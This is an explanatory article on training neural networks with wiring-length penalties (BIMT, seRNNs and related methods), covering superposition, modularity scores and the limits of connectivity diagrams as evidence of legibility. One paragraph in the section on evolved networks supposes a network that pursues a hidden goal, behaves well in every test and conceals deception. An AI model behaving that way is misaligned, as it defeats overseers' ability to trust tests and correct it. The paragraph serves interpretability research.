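# Visual simplicity and computational legibility in neural networks trained with wiring-length penalties

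## Wiring penalties, superposition and what it means to read a network

An artificial neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants come from training on examples. Its builders can print out every constant and still be unable to say how the formula arrives at a given answer. One proposal for making such networks easier to understand, inspired by the anatomy of brains, gives every part of the network a position in space and adds a training penalty that grows with the length of the connections. Networks trained this way end up with few, mostly short connections, and drawings of them often look as if a person could follow them. It is harder to determine whether a person can follow the computation itself, and the answer depends on ideas from machine learning, neuroscience and the general study of networks.

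### Units, weights and the price of a connection

A unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are usually arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last holds the answer. Each hidden layer in between takes its inputs from the layer before it. In a recurrent network, the hidden units also feed back into one another, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next.

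Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Anything a designer adds to the loss comes down as well. The L1 penalty adds the absolute size of every weight:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters. The penalty pulls on a weight just as hard when the weight is already small, so weights that do little for accuracy shrink to zero, or so close to it that deleting them makes no noticeable difference. A wiring-length penalty multiplies each term by the distance $d_{ij}$ between the two units:

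$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Two weights of 0.5, one spanning a distance of 1 and the other a distance of 4, each add 0.5 to the L1 penalty. Under the wiring-length penalty, the short one adds 0.5 and the long one adds 2, so the long connection must improve accuracy about four times as much to be worth keeping. The two main methods built on this idea are brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), for layered networks, and the spatially embedded recurrent network (seRNN).

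In a connectivity diagram, each unit is a point and each weight is a line, usually thicker for larger weights. Two fully connected layers of 100 units each have 10,000 lines between them, so many that they blur into grey. After training with a wiring-length penalty, most of the lines are gone and the rest tend to form clusters.

### Five features in two dimensions

The diagram shows units, but someone trying to understand a network mostly wants to know about features. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate quantity, that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a curved edge. The term is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and does not firmly commit to any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the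 internal mechanisms of networks, adds a causal condition that changing the feature inside the network should change the associated behaviour.

Reading a network would be easy if each unit stood for one feature. Some units do, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known example, a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

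One explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units or dimensions, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. One of these networks passes five input features through a hidden layer of only two dimensions, then has to reconstruct all five using the same weights in reverse, followed by a bias and a ReLU. When the features were active nearly all the time, the trained network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

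Two numbers can represent five features, as long as only one feature is active at a time. Each feature has its own arrow of length one in a plane, and the five arrows are 72 degrees apart. The network stores a feature by adding its arrow to the hidden state, and reads it back by measuring how far the hidden state extends along that arrow. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its reading is 1, but its two neighbours also read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two far arrows read −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees). Those four false readings are the interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones, though it also reduces the true reading to 0.69.

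When features 1 and 3 are active together, each has a readout of 0.19, because the other subtracts 0.81. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, has a readout of 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only the output for feature 2 is above zero, so the network's output is wrong. Two neighbouring features that are active together do come out correctly. If each feature is independently active on a tenth of inputs, two or more coincide on about 8% of inputs, so mistakes of this kind are infrequent. Superposition therefore helps when features are rare and stops helping when they are common.

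The connectivity diagram for the storing half of this network has five input points, two hidden points and, if one arrow lies along an axis, nine lines. The diagram is simple, but the first hidden unit responds to all five features, positively to three and negatively to two, and the second responds to four. Neither unit can therefore be labelled with a meaning.

Elhage and colleagues stress that it is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks. A polysemantic unit also doesn't prove that superposition is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the word only when the directions of the features overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. If two features lie along the axes of two units and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, but the two directions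 are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe polysemantic units in networks with spare capacity. Random starting weights can put several features on one unit, and training that favours sparsity can keep them there. An L1 penalty favours sparsity, so a network trained with a wiring penalty could have units like this even when many others are unused.

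### Mixed and distributed codes

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to a mixture of task variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex during a complex cognitive task. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats it as neuroscience's name for polysemanticity. The concepts overlap, but equating them hides the fact that mixed selectivity has nothing to do with a shortage of units, a difference that matters for wiring penalties.

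For example, suppose unit A follows one yes-or-no variable, unit B follows another, and the network must produce 1 when exactly one of the two is true and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of A and B can do this. If the network also has a unit C that is active only when both are true, the sum A + B − 2C always gives the right answer. C responds to a combination of variables because the task needs the combination, and it would be just as useful in a network with a thousand spare units. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction. The proposed benefit of mixed selectivity is that a population's activity spans more dimensions, which lets a simple readout make more distinctions, whereas superposition concerns how many features a layer of fixed width can hold. Mixed units appear readily in trained recurrent networks. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent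 computation* found that about 22% of units in a network that switched between judging colour and judging motion responded both to the current rule and to the stimulus.

In distributed computation, one function is spread over many units, and no single unit is essential to it. For example, ten units might each carry a tenth of the same signal. None of them mixes variables, and there is no superposition because there are fewer features than units, but anyone who studied a single unit would badly underestimate what the group does. Barez and colleagues trace the study of concepts distributed across units to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986.

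### Structural modularity and functional specialization

The clusters in a connectivity diagram invite another inference, that each cluster does a job. Structural modularity is the part of this that one can score from the lines alone. The usual statistic is Q, which Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, writes as

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

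where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a line joins units $i$ and $j$ and 0 if not, $k_i$ is the number of lines that end at unit $i$, and $m$ is the total number of lines. The term $\delta(g_i, g_j)$ equals 1 when the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the number of lines one would expect between the pair if someone redrew all the lines at random while keeping each unit's count. Q is therefore the share of lines that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance.

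Two triangles joined by a single line have seven lines, six of them inside a triangle. The share inside is 0.86, the share expected by chance is 0.5, and Q is the difference, 0.36. Putting all six points in one group gives a Q of 0. Researchers search for the grouping with the highest Q and report that value as the network's score.

Functional specialization is the degree to which a group of units performs one separable part of the task. The modularity score Q cannot measure it because the formula does not include the units' activity. To apply Q to a neural network, a researcher has to choose how to convert weights into graph edges. If that rule uses only the size of the weights, two strong connections that always cancel each other count as much as two that carry a signal. To find out whether a cluster is specialized, researchers have to record its activity or interfere with it.

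### From brains to evolved networks

The idea that pressure to save wiring produces modules came from biology. Nerve fibres take material and energy to build and run, and long ones delay signals. Several studies suggest that the total length of wiring in brains is close to a minimum. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, one of the founders of neuroscience, suggested in the nineteenth century that this pressure might produce modularity as a side effect. In 1992 Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan found that favouring short connections made simulated networks more modular, but a later attempt with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result.

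Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested the hypothesis with simulated evolution. Their networks received input from a retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as an "object", and the network had to detect whether both sides contained one. The networks had at most 8, 4 and 2 units in their three hidden layers, and every weight was −2, −1, 1 or 2. In each run, a population of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations by random mutation and selection. In 50 runs, selection was based only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the hidden units placed to minimise that sum. This cost affected selection only a quarter of the time.

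The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The networks with the cost were also slightly more accurate, with a median of 100% correct against 98%, and they adapted much faster when the question changed to whether *either* side held an object, taking a median of 3 generations against 65. Clune and colleagues then split each network into the two groups that maximized Q. The left and right pixels fell into different groups in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it.

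The 56% figure describes only the wiring. A stricter check looked for a pair of units, one whose output answered the left question perfectly and one whose output did the same for the right. Such a pair existed in 39% of the runs with the wiring penalty and, again, in none without it. So even on a task that divides neatly in two, most runs with the penalty had no such pair. The sub-answers may have been spread across several units, which would make them harder to read.

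Another control makes it harder to infer function from clusters. Clune and colleagues gave the networks a task with no separable parts, which needed information from all eight pixels at once. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the divisible task. Clusters can therefore appear because they lower the connection cost, even when there is no division of labour for them to reflect. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016) that connection costs also lead to modules nested within modules. Clune and colleagues wrote that functional modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand, which is plausible, but they measured structure, accuracy and speed of adaptation.

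Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, took up modularity because they hoped that a network with visible parts would be easier to inspect. One worry is that training could produce a network that runs its own search for ways to reach some goal, although nobody designed it to. Such a network might behave well in every test. Barez and colleagues list intentions that do not show in a system's outputs, such as deception, as a case where researchers have to study the mechanism as well as the behaviour. If the goal sat in one module with only a few connections to the rest of the network, an inspector might be able to find it, work out what it was and perhaps change it. This is a lot to expect from a wiring cost, because the search would have to occupy a module and that module would have to be readable.

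### Visual simplicity and computational legibility

A diagram is visually simple when it has few, short and clearly grouped visible lines. A network is computationally legible when someone can state its computation briefly and use that statement to predict its behaviour, including what happens after an intervention such as silencing a unit. The pentagon network has a very simple diagram. It is also legible, but only to a person who knows about the five directions, and that person did not learn about them by asking what each hidden unit stands for. A wiring-length penalty affects the lines in the diagram. It is an open question how often the network also becomes legible, and how anyone could tell from a tidy diagram.

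## How a distance penalty reshapes a network during training

The hidden units of an ordinary layered network have no meaningful order. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights and biases, changes neither the network's outputs nor its L1 penalty, so ordinary training does not push units that work together to sit side by side. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, conjectured that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains, where longer fibres use more resources. Their method, BIMT, breaks the symmetry by giving every unit a position and penalizing longer connections more heavily.

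### Positions, lengths and the loss

BIMT usually lays a network out on a flat sheet. Each layer forms a horizontal row, its units stand at equal intervals across a width $A$, and neighbouring rows are a distance $y^*$ apart. The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its two units plus the gap between the rows:

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{i,k}| + y^*$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is the horizontal position of unit $k$ in layer $i$. Each weight costs its absolute size times its length, and each bias costs its absolute size times $y^*$. The total loss is

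$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \lambda\left(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + \sum_{i,k} y^*\,|b_{ik}|\right)$$

The strength $\lambda$ works as before, and the width $A$ sets how much sideways distance matters compared with the distance $y^*$ that every connection must cover between rows. At $A = 0$, all the units in a row share one point, every connection has length $y^*$, and the penalty is plain L1. Liu and colleagues used $A = 2$ and $y^* = 0.1$ in their experiments on mathematical formulas. A connection that runs straight up then has length 0.1, and one that crosses the full width has length about 2.1, so the penalty on it is 21 times as large for the same weight. For most other tasks they used $y^* = 0.5$, which lowers the ratio to 5. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a strength equal to $\lambda$ times the length of the connection.

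Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ during training. For the formulas, they set it to 0.001 for 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. For modular addition and permutations, they used the same pattern with values a hundred times larger. This schedule presumably lets the network learn the task first, then lose most of its connections, and then recover some accuracy with those that remain. For a digit classifier and a small transformer, $\lambda$ only rose, from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, with 10,000 steps at each value.

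A distance penalty can change how a network computes its answer, as well as how many connections it has. In one example, a small classifier learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, with one output per crescent. For the first 1,000 steps, it mostly learned to fit the data. Over the next 2,000, it shed connections evenly, so both outputs still had units feeding them. It then dropped every useful connection to one output and finished with six useful hidden units. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so the network could vary just one and avoid the penalty for wiring the other.

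### Swapping units

Gradient descent is poorly suited to moving a unit because it adjusts weights in small steps. Suppose a useful hidden unit is at the right edge of the sheet while its input and output are at the left edge. To relocate it, training would have to build up a copy on the left while the original faded, and the intermediate networks might be worse than the starting one. The long connections can therefore persist even though a layout with shorter connections exists.

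BIMT deals with this through a separate search. Every 200 steps, the algorithm gives each unit an importance score, the sum of the absolute weights going in and coming out:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_p |w_{i,p,j}| + \sum_q |w_{i+1,j,q}|$$

The algorithm takes the $k$ highest-scoring units in each layer (6 for the formulas, 30 for most other tasks) and calculates, for each of them, how swapping it with any other unit in its layer would change the distance penalty. It then makes the swap that reduces the penalty most, if any swap reduces it. Testing every possible ordering of a layer would take far too long. Inputs and outputs can also be swapped unless the experimenter forbids it, as Liu and colleagues did for image pixels.

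Suppose the unit at the right edge ($x = 2$) has an incoming weight of 3 from an input at $x = 0$ and an outgoing weight of 2 to an output at $x = 0$. With $y^* = 0.1$, the distance penalty on the two connections is $(3 + 2) \times 2.1 = 10.5$. Swapping the unit with an idle one at $x = 0$ reduces the penalty to $(3 + 2) \times 0.1 = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the swap lowers the loss by 0.1.

None of that improvement comes from the error. What the next layer receives from this one is a sum,

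$$\sum_j v_j\,\phi(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight out of it and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The network after the swap gives exactly the same output for every possible input, and each unit responds to exactly what it responded to before. If the unit was polysemantic at $x = 2$, it is polysemantic at $x = 0$. The tidiness that a swap adds immediately is therefore purely a matter of layout.

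A swap changes the connection lengths used in the penalty, so it can still affect what the network computes, but only through further training. In the example, the pull towards zero on the two weights drops from 0.021 to 0.001, so they are more likely to survive. If the other unit had been in use, its connections might have become longer, and training would then pull their weights towards zero more strongly.

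### Separating the ingredients

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of training a network with two hidden layers to compute $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$ from four inputs.

| Training | Distance in the loss | Swaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | Dense, with slightly lower test error than BIMT |
| L1 | No | No | Fairly sparse, but not modular; higher test error than BIMT |
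| L1 + local | Yes | No | Reasonably readable, with some long connections left |
| L1 + swap | No | Yes | Reasonably readable |
| BIMT (all three) | Yes | Yes | Simplest diagram, with two parallel modules |

The L1 + swap result is odd. With no distances in the loss, a swap doesn't change the error, the penalty, or the gradient for each weight. If an L1 run and an L1 + swap run start from the same weights and use the same examples, they should end with the same network, except for the order of its units, provided that the training algorithm's running averages for each weight move with the units. Yet Liu and colleagues judged one diagram reasonably interpretable and the other not modular. They do add, with an important qualification, that the full method gives the most interpretable network "at least visually".

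A pruning test on the same problem compared the networks without relying on how they looked when drawn. Liu and colleagues set all parameters below a threshold to zero, raised the threshold step by step and recorded the test error. BIMT and L1 + local did best, ahead of plain L1. Including distance in the loss thus made the network easier to prune, but adding swaps, as BIMT does, brought no clear further gain.

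The distance penalty also changes the pattern of connections. In the journal version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report that BIMT gave a higher modularity score Q than either plain or L1 training on every test problem, averaged over five random starts. Q depends on which units connect and not on their positions, so swapping units' positions cannot raise it directly, and the wiring itself must have become more modular. Networks trained with BIMT were less accurate on some tasks. On three formula tasks, the test error with BIMT was between 1.3 and 11 times the error without it, though still small, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. Accuracy on modular addition and permutations stayed at 100%.

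### Adapting the method to transformers

Swapping units is harder in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Liu and colleagues applied the length penalty to every trained matrix that multiplies a vector, including those that compute attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. Attention runs in several parallel "heads", each with its own weights. Swapping units between heads would change the network's output, so BIMT only swaps units within a head or exchanges whole heads in the same layer.

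A transformer also has a residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Entry 7 has to represent the same thing in every layer, so all the layers must share one ordering. Moving an entry to shorten connections in one layer can lengthen them in another, so the algorithm can only look for an ordering that keeps the total connection length low.

The third change was to remove LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers in the stream to a standard spread. Liu and colleagues say it conflicts with sparsity. For example, if all the weights feeding a LayerNorm step shrink by the same factor, the step cancels the change, so the penalty falls but no connection disappears. Removing LayerNorm worked for their transformer, which had two layers, one head per layer and a stream of 32 numbers. Its task was to infer a slope from one example and apply it to a new number. They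 have no principled way to keep LayerNorm, and they leave open whether the method works at larger scale.

### Recurrent networks and communicability

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network with 400 hidden units on a square grid, trained on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. All the weights had an L1 penalty, and the recurrent ones had an additional penalty for length. About 100 units remained important, mostly in the middle of the grid, where the length penalty is lowest because the average distance to other units is shortest. Connection strength fell quickly with distance but had a second, smaller peak further out, which Liu, Khona and colleagues attribute to links between modules. They also checked the symmetry argument and found that, in networks trained with L1 alone, units with similar functions were no closer together than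 in 10,000 random rearrangements of the same units.

The seRNN, which Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, has no swaps. Its units, typically 100 in a box of 5 by 5 by 4, stay where they are. Its loss multiplies each recurrent weight by two factors instead of one:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|\,D_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

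$D_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between units $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$ plays the role of $\lambda$. $C_{ij}$ is the communicability of the pair, a measure of how easily a signal can get from one unit to the other by any route, direct or indirect. The formula is

$$C = e^{M} = I + M + \frac{M^2}{2!} + \frac{M^3}{3!} + \dots, \qquad M = S^{-1/2}\,|W|\,S^{-1/2}$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with the total connection strength of each unit. Dividing by the strengths keeps a few very large weights from dominating. An entry of $M$ is the direct connection between two units, an entry of $M^2$ adds up all the two-step routes between them, $M^3$ covers the three-step routes, and so on. The factorials make long routes count for much less than short ones.

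In a chain of three units with a weight of 1 in both directions between neighbours, the strengths are 1, 2 and 1, so each direct connection has an entry of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, in $M$. Adding up the series gives a communicability of 0.83 between neighbours and 0.27 between the two ends, which have no direct connection. If two weights have the same size and span the same distance, the penalty is larger for the one between the pair with higher communicability. The penalty is therefore highest for strong, long connections between units that can already reach each other easily.

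### Learned positions and positions from brains

In BIMT and the seRNN, the available positions are fixed in advance. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) let the units move freely instead. They argue that this would fail if distance were only penalised, because all the units would probably drift to the centre, where the penalty on every connection would be zero and the pressure to form modules would disappear. BIMT avoids this because its units swap places among fixed positions, so they cannot gather at one point. Mészáros and colleagues used spiking networks, in which units communicate through brief pulses, and made distance useful by setting the delay of each pulse equal to the distance it travels.

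A unit can then move in whichever direction reduces the error. If $d_{ji}$ is the delay from unit $i$ to unit $j$, the effect of shifting unit $i$ sideways is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_{ji}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_{ij}}\right)\frac{x_i - x_j}{d_{ji}}$$

Each term pushes the unit away from unit $j$ or towards it, depending on whether a longer or shorter delay between the pair would reduce the task loss. Moving a unit changes when its pulses arrive and therefore changes the output, whereas a BIMT swap leaves the output unchanged. Mészáros and colleagues applied the distance penalty only when updating the weights, not the positions, so the network could not reduce the penalty just by moving its units closer together.

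Other groups take the positions from anatomy. Sevenster (2025), in *Cortically Embedded RNNs*, placed units according to the geometry of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used a dataset from mouse visual cortex that records the position, wiring and activity of the same neurons. They compared eleven variants on three decision tasks, with 20 runs each. A standard seRNN on an artificial grid reached 62% on the first task and stayed at chance on the other two. A version with real neuron positions, and with starting weights derived from the neurons' activity, reached 92%, 87% and 95%. Most of the gain came from the starting weights, and shuffling these among pairs of neurons made no significant difference. Real positions helped less. The high scores are therefore weak evidence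 that the distance penalty itself improves performance.

Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, gave each of 100 units the position of a region in the left half of the human brain. Their penalty does not add up lengths:

$$\lambda\left(1 - r(W, P) + \frac{\lVert W \rVert^2}{n}\right)$$

$P$ is a table of how close each pair of regions is, $r$ is the correlation between $P$ and the recurrent weights, and $n$ is the number of units. The penalty is low when nearby regions have higher weights than distant ones, regardless of the total amount of wiring. Because the correlation uses signed weights, a large negative weight between distant regions can also lower the penalty. The squared term keeps weights small but, unlike an L1 penalty, rarely makes them exactly zero. During training, the resemblance between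 the weights and the geometry rose steeply, then partly fell as the network learned its memory task and long connections and highly connected hubs appeared. Beyh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the task requires connections that geometry alone would not produce.

### The topology that results

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*. They tested four penalties (L1, distance only, communicability only, and the full seRNN penalty). For each penalty, they trained 1,000 ordinary recurrent networks and 100 spiking networks, raising $\gamma$ gradually from one network to the next. The ordinary networks had to remember a goal and choose the option closer to it, and the spiking ones had to recognise spoken digits.

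Modularity rose during training under both the L1 and seRNN penalties, but it rose further in the seRNNs. The clearer difference was in the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections hold most of the total weight and high when the weight is evenly spread. More modular seRNNs had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. Networks with the distance-only penalty had the lowest entropy, which suggests that distance, more than communicability, concentrates the weight. Position still leaves most of the wiring unexplained. Sheeran and colleagues report a correlation between weight and distance of −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 near the end, when a straight-line fit on distance accounts for about 8% of the variation in the weights.

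Sheeran and colleagues call this connectivity readily interpretable given the constraints on the network. They mean that someone who knows the penalty can explain why the strong connections are where they are, which is different from explaining what those connections compute.

*Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the penalty's strength and the network's size. Stronger penalties produced sparser, more modular networks with shorter connections, though some long connections always remained. The networks also became more "small-world", combining dense local clusters with short routes between any two units. Strengths of 0.05 to 0.10 best balanced these properties with accuracy. Strong penalties affected networks of 100 or more units differently from networks of 50.

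It is less clear how much of this depends on distance. Clune and colleagues' connection cost still produced much more modular networks when the inputs were placed at random, with a median Q of 0.35. In the spiking networks that Mészáros and colleagues trained, modularity kept rising as the penalty got stronger only when the penalty included distance. Local clustering, a measure of how often a unit's neighbours also connect to one another, was higher with plain L1. Shakiba and colleagues replaced the communicability factor with a term that matched the network's overall distribution of communicability to the mouse data. Accuracy stayed high and entropy low, but modularity was weak, even though low entropy and modularity usually appear together. "Brain-like topology" therefore covers several measures, and different penalties affect them separately.

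### What the loss leaves free

All these penalties depend only on weights and positions, not on what a unit represents or how active it is. For example, if the last weight changes sign in the previous section's network for A + B − 2C, the network computes A + B + 2C and gets the task wrong, but a penalty on absolute weights and lengths stays the same. Only the error term differs between the two networks, and it depends only on their outputs.

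The error term doesn't reward single-purpose units either, and the wiring penalty can work against them. Suppose a network has to add two positive inputs. It can pass each through its own hidden unit, which takes four weights of 1, or pass both through a shared unit, which takes three. If all the connections are equally long, the shared unit incurs a smaller penalty, and it mixes the two inputs. This example doesn't prove that wiring penalties generally produce mixed units, but it is a reason not to expect pure ones. Achterberg and colleagues describe the code in their seRNNs as mixed-selective.

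Penalties on wiring can still constrain a computation indirectly. The distance between two units is the same in both directions, and Sheeran and colleagues suggest that this is why the weights in the two directions become more alike as the seRNN penalty grows. A perfectly symmetric weight matrix has only real eigenvalues, which in a linear approximation rules out activity that rotates smoothly through a cycle of patterns. The eigenvalues of their seRNNs moved towards the real line. The penalty therefore narrowed the range of dynamics the networks used, but it did not determine which unit carried which variable.

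Some distance penalties also leave out some of the weights. In the seRNN, every hidden unit receives the input, and the penalty covers only the recurrent weights. A unit can therefore take in any combination of inputs without penalty before any recurrent connection is used. *Growing Brains* penalizes the size of input weights but not their length, while BIMT for layered networks penalizes both.

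## What a connectivity diagram shows and what it leaves out

In their published diagrams of BIMT networks, Liu and colleagues draw a line for every weight, however small. The line's thickness is proportional to the weight's absolute value divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer. Positive weights are blue and negative ones are red. They explain that the diagrams look sparse because the naked eye cannot make out very thin lines.

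The thin lines exist because training rarely brings a weight to exactly zero. The penalty steadily pushes weights toward zero, so a training step tends to carry a small weight slightly past it, and the next step brings it back. Weights that do nothing for the task therefore hover near zero, but a weight that still contributes a little can be just as small, and the lines for both are too faint to see.

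### Thickness and cut-offs

The thickness of each line is scaled to the largest weight in its layer. A weight of 0.5 gets a line of full thickness if it is the largest, but only a tenth of that if the largest is 5. A reader can therefore compare lines within a layer but not between layers. When a layer's largest weight grows during training, the layer's other lines get thinner, so the diagram can look sparser even though most of the weights have stayed the same.

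A diagram's layout can also differ from the positions used in the loss. In the modular addition network, the two input numbers have the same positions in the penalty, but the figure separates them vertically.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues also plot every weight of their recurrent network and note that some are not visible in the plot. For their statistics, they count a connection as active if the absolute value of its weight is above 0.01, and a unit as active if the variance of its activity, summed over the tasks, is above 0.001. Their measure of total wiring length includes only active connections.

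Applying a cut-off to each weight separately can hide the combined effect of many small weights. Each hidden unit in that network has 400 incoming recurrent weights. If all of them were 0.009 and all the units had an activity of 1, they would add 3.6 to the unit's input, though none would count as an active connection. With random signs, the typical sum would be only about 0.18. The first case is extreme, and the penalty works against it, because all 400 sending units would need incoming connections of their own to carry the signal.

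### Parts of the network without a line

The diagrams do not show biases. For the network that separates two crescents of points, Liu and colleagues wrote out a formula from the few weights that remained. Two of the network's units take the same input coordinate, $x_1$, and compute $\sigma(1.34x_1)$ and $\sigma(2.32x_1 - 2.07)$, where $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. In the diagram, each unit has one line from $x_1$, and the second unit's line is 1.7 times as thick. The bias of −2.07 has no line, although it moves the point where the argument of $\sigma$ turns positive from $x_1 = 0$ to $x_1 = 0.89$.

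The nonlinear function is missing as well, and it can matter as much as the weights. Another formula that Liu and colleagues extracted from a trained network approximates $x^2$ as $-1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$. Keeping all three constants and replacing the SiLU with a ReLU gives a different function with an identical diagram:

| $x$ | $x^2$ | With SiLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
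| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.49 |

The SiLU version is a rough parabola, while the ReLU version is a V with straight sides.

The crescent figure also omits the final softmax, which turns the two outputs into probabilities by comparing them. The output that lost its useful connections therefore looks inactive in the diagram, although its probability still varies with the input.

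The transformer figure leaves out the most. Liu and colleagues draw the matrices of trained weights, but the product of queries and keys, which determines how much information passes from one position to another, has no trained weights of its own, so it has no lines. It also changes with every input, while the lines in a diagram are fixed. For clarity, Liu and colleagues show only the last block, which takes in the new number $x$ and predicts $y$, and they ignore its attention to earlier blocks. Since $x$ contains no information about the slope that the network has to infer, the last block must get that information through the attention that the figure leaves out.

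### Why a long wire can look thin

Even among the connections that do get lines, thickness can be a poor guide to importance, and a wiring-length penalty makes this worse. Suppose a ReLU unit has an input wire of length 10 with weight $u$ and an output wire of length 1 with weight $v$. Both weights are positive and the bias is zero. The unit passes on

$$v\,\max(0, ux) = uv\,\max(0, x)$$

so only the product of the weights affects the output. If the task needs a product of 1, any $u$ will do as long as $v = 1/u$, and the penalty is

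$$10u + \frac{1}{u}$$

With both weights equal to 1, the penalty is 11. It is lowest where the derivative, $10 - 1/u^2$, is zero, which gives $u = 0.316$ and $v = 3.16$. Each wire then adds 3.16 to the penalty, for a total of 6.32. The long wire has a tenth of the weight of the short one, although it carries the unit's entire signal.

The diagram scales line thickness within each layer, so the long wire looks thin only if its layer also contains larger weights. Suppose a second unit has the lengths reversed, with an input wire of length 1 and an output wire of length 10. Its best weights are 3.16 and 0.316. Each unit now has one thick line and one thin line, which is a tenth as thick as the other unit's line in the same layer. Both units pass on their signals equally strongly, and deleting any one of the four lines silences its unit completely.

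The loss favours this arrangement of one short, thick line and one long, thin line over two medium ones. If the input and output are a fixed distance of 11 apart, a unit halfway between them has two wires of length 5.5 and a lowest possible penalty of 11. Moving the unit to a distance of 1 from either end lowers that penalty to 6.32. With the lengths that Liu and colleagues used for formulas, the ratio between the two weights could reach 21. Swaps make long wires less common but cannot eliminate them where inputs and outputs have to stay in place, as image pixels do.

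These results come from a calculation on the loss, with the product of the weights held fixed, not from measurements of a trained network. The calculation is exact only for units like the ReLU, whose output doubles whenever the input doubles. This is not exactly true of the SiLU, so the calculation is only approximate for the formula networks. If the unit has a bias, the bias has to scale together with the incoming weights, as in the definition of the symmetry in *Path-conditioned training* (2026), and BIMT's penalty on biases then shifts the best weights a little. Training may also fail to find the version of the network with the lowest penalty. *Path-SGD* (2015) showed that two ReLU networks with the same function can compute very different functions after a single gradient descent update.

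In the seRNN, the effect could be stronger, because the penalty applies only to recurrent weights. If its units are ReLUs and one of them receives a recurrent connection but feeds only the output, the recurrent weight and its penalty can shrink towards zero while the output weight grows to compensate. A loop of recurrent connections is less vulnerable to this, because rescaling its units leaves the product of the weights around the loop unchanged.

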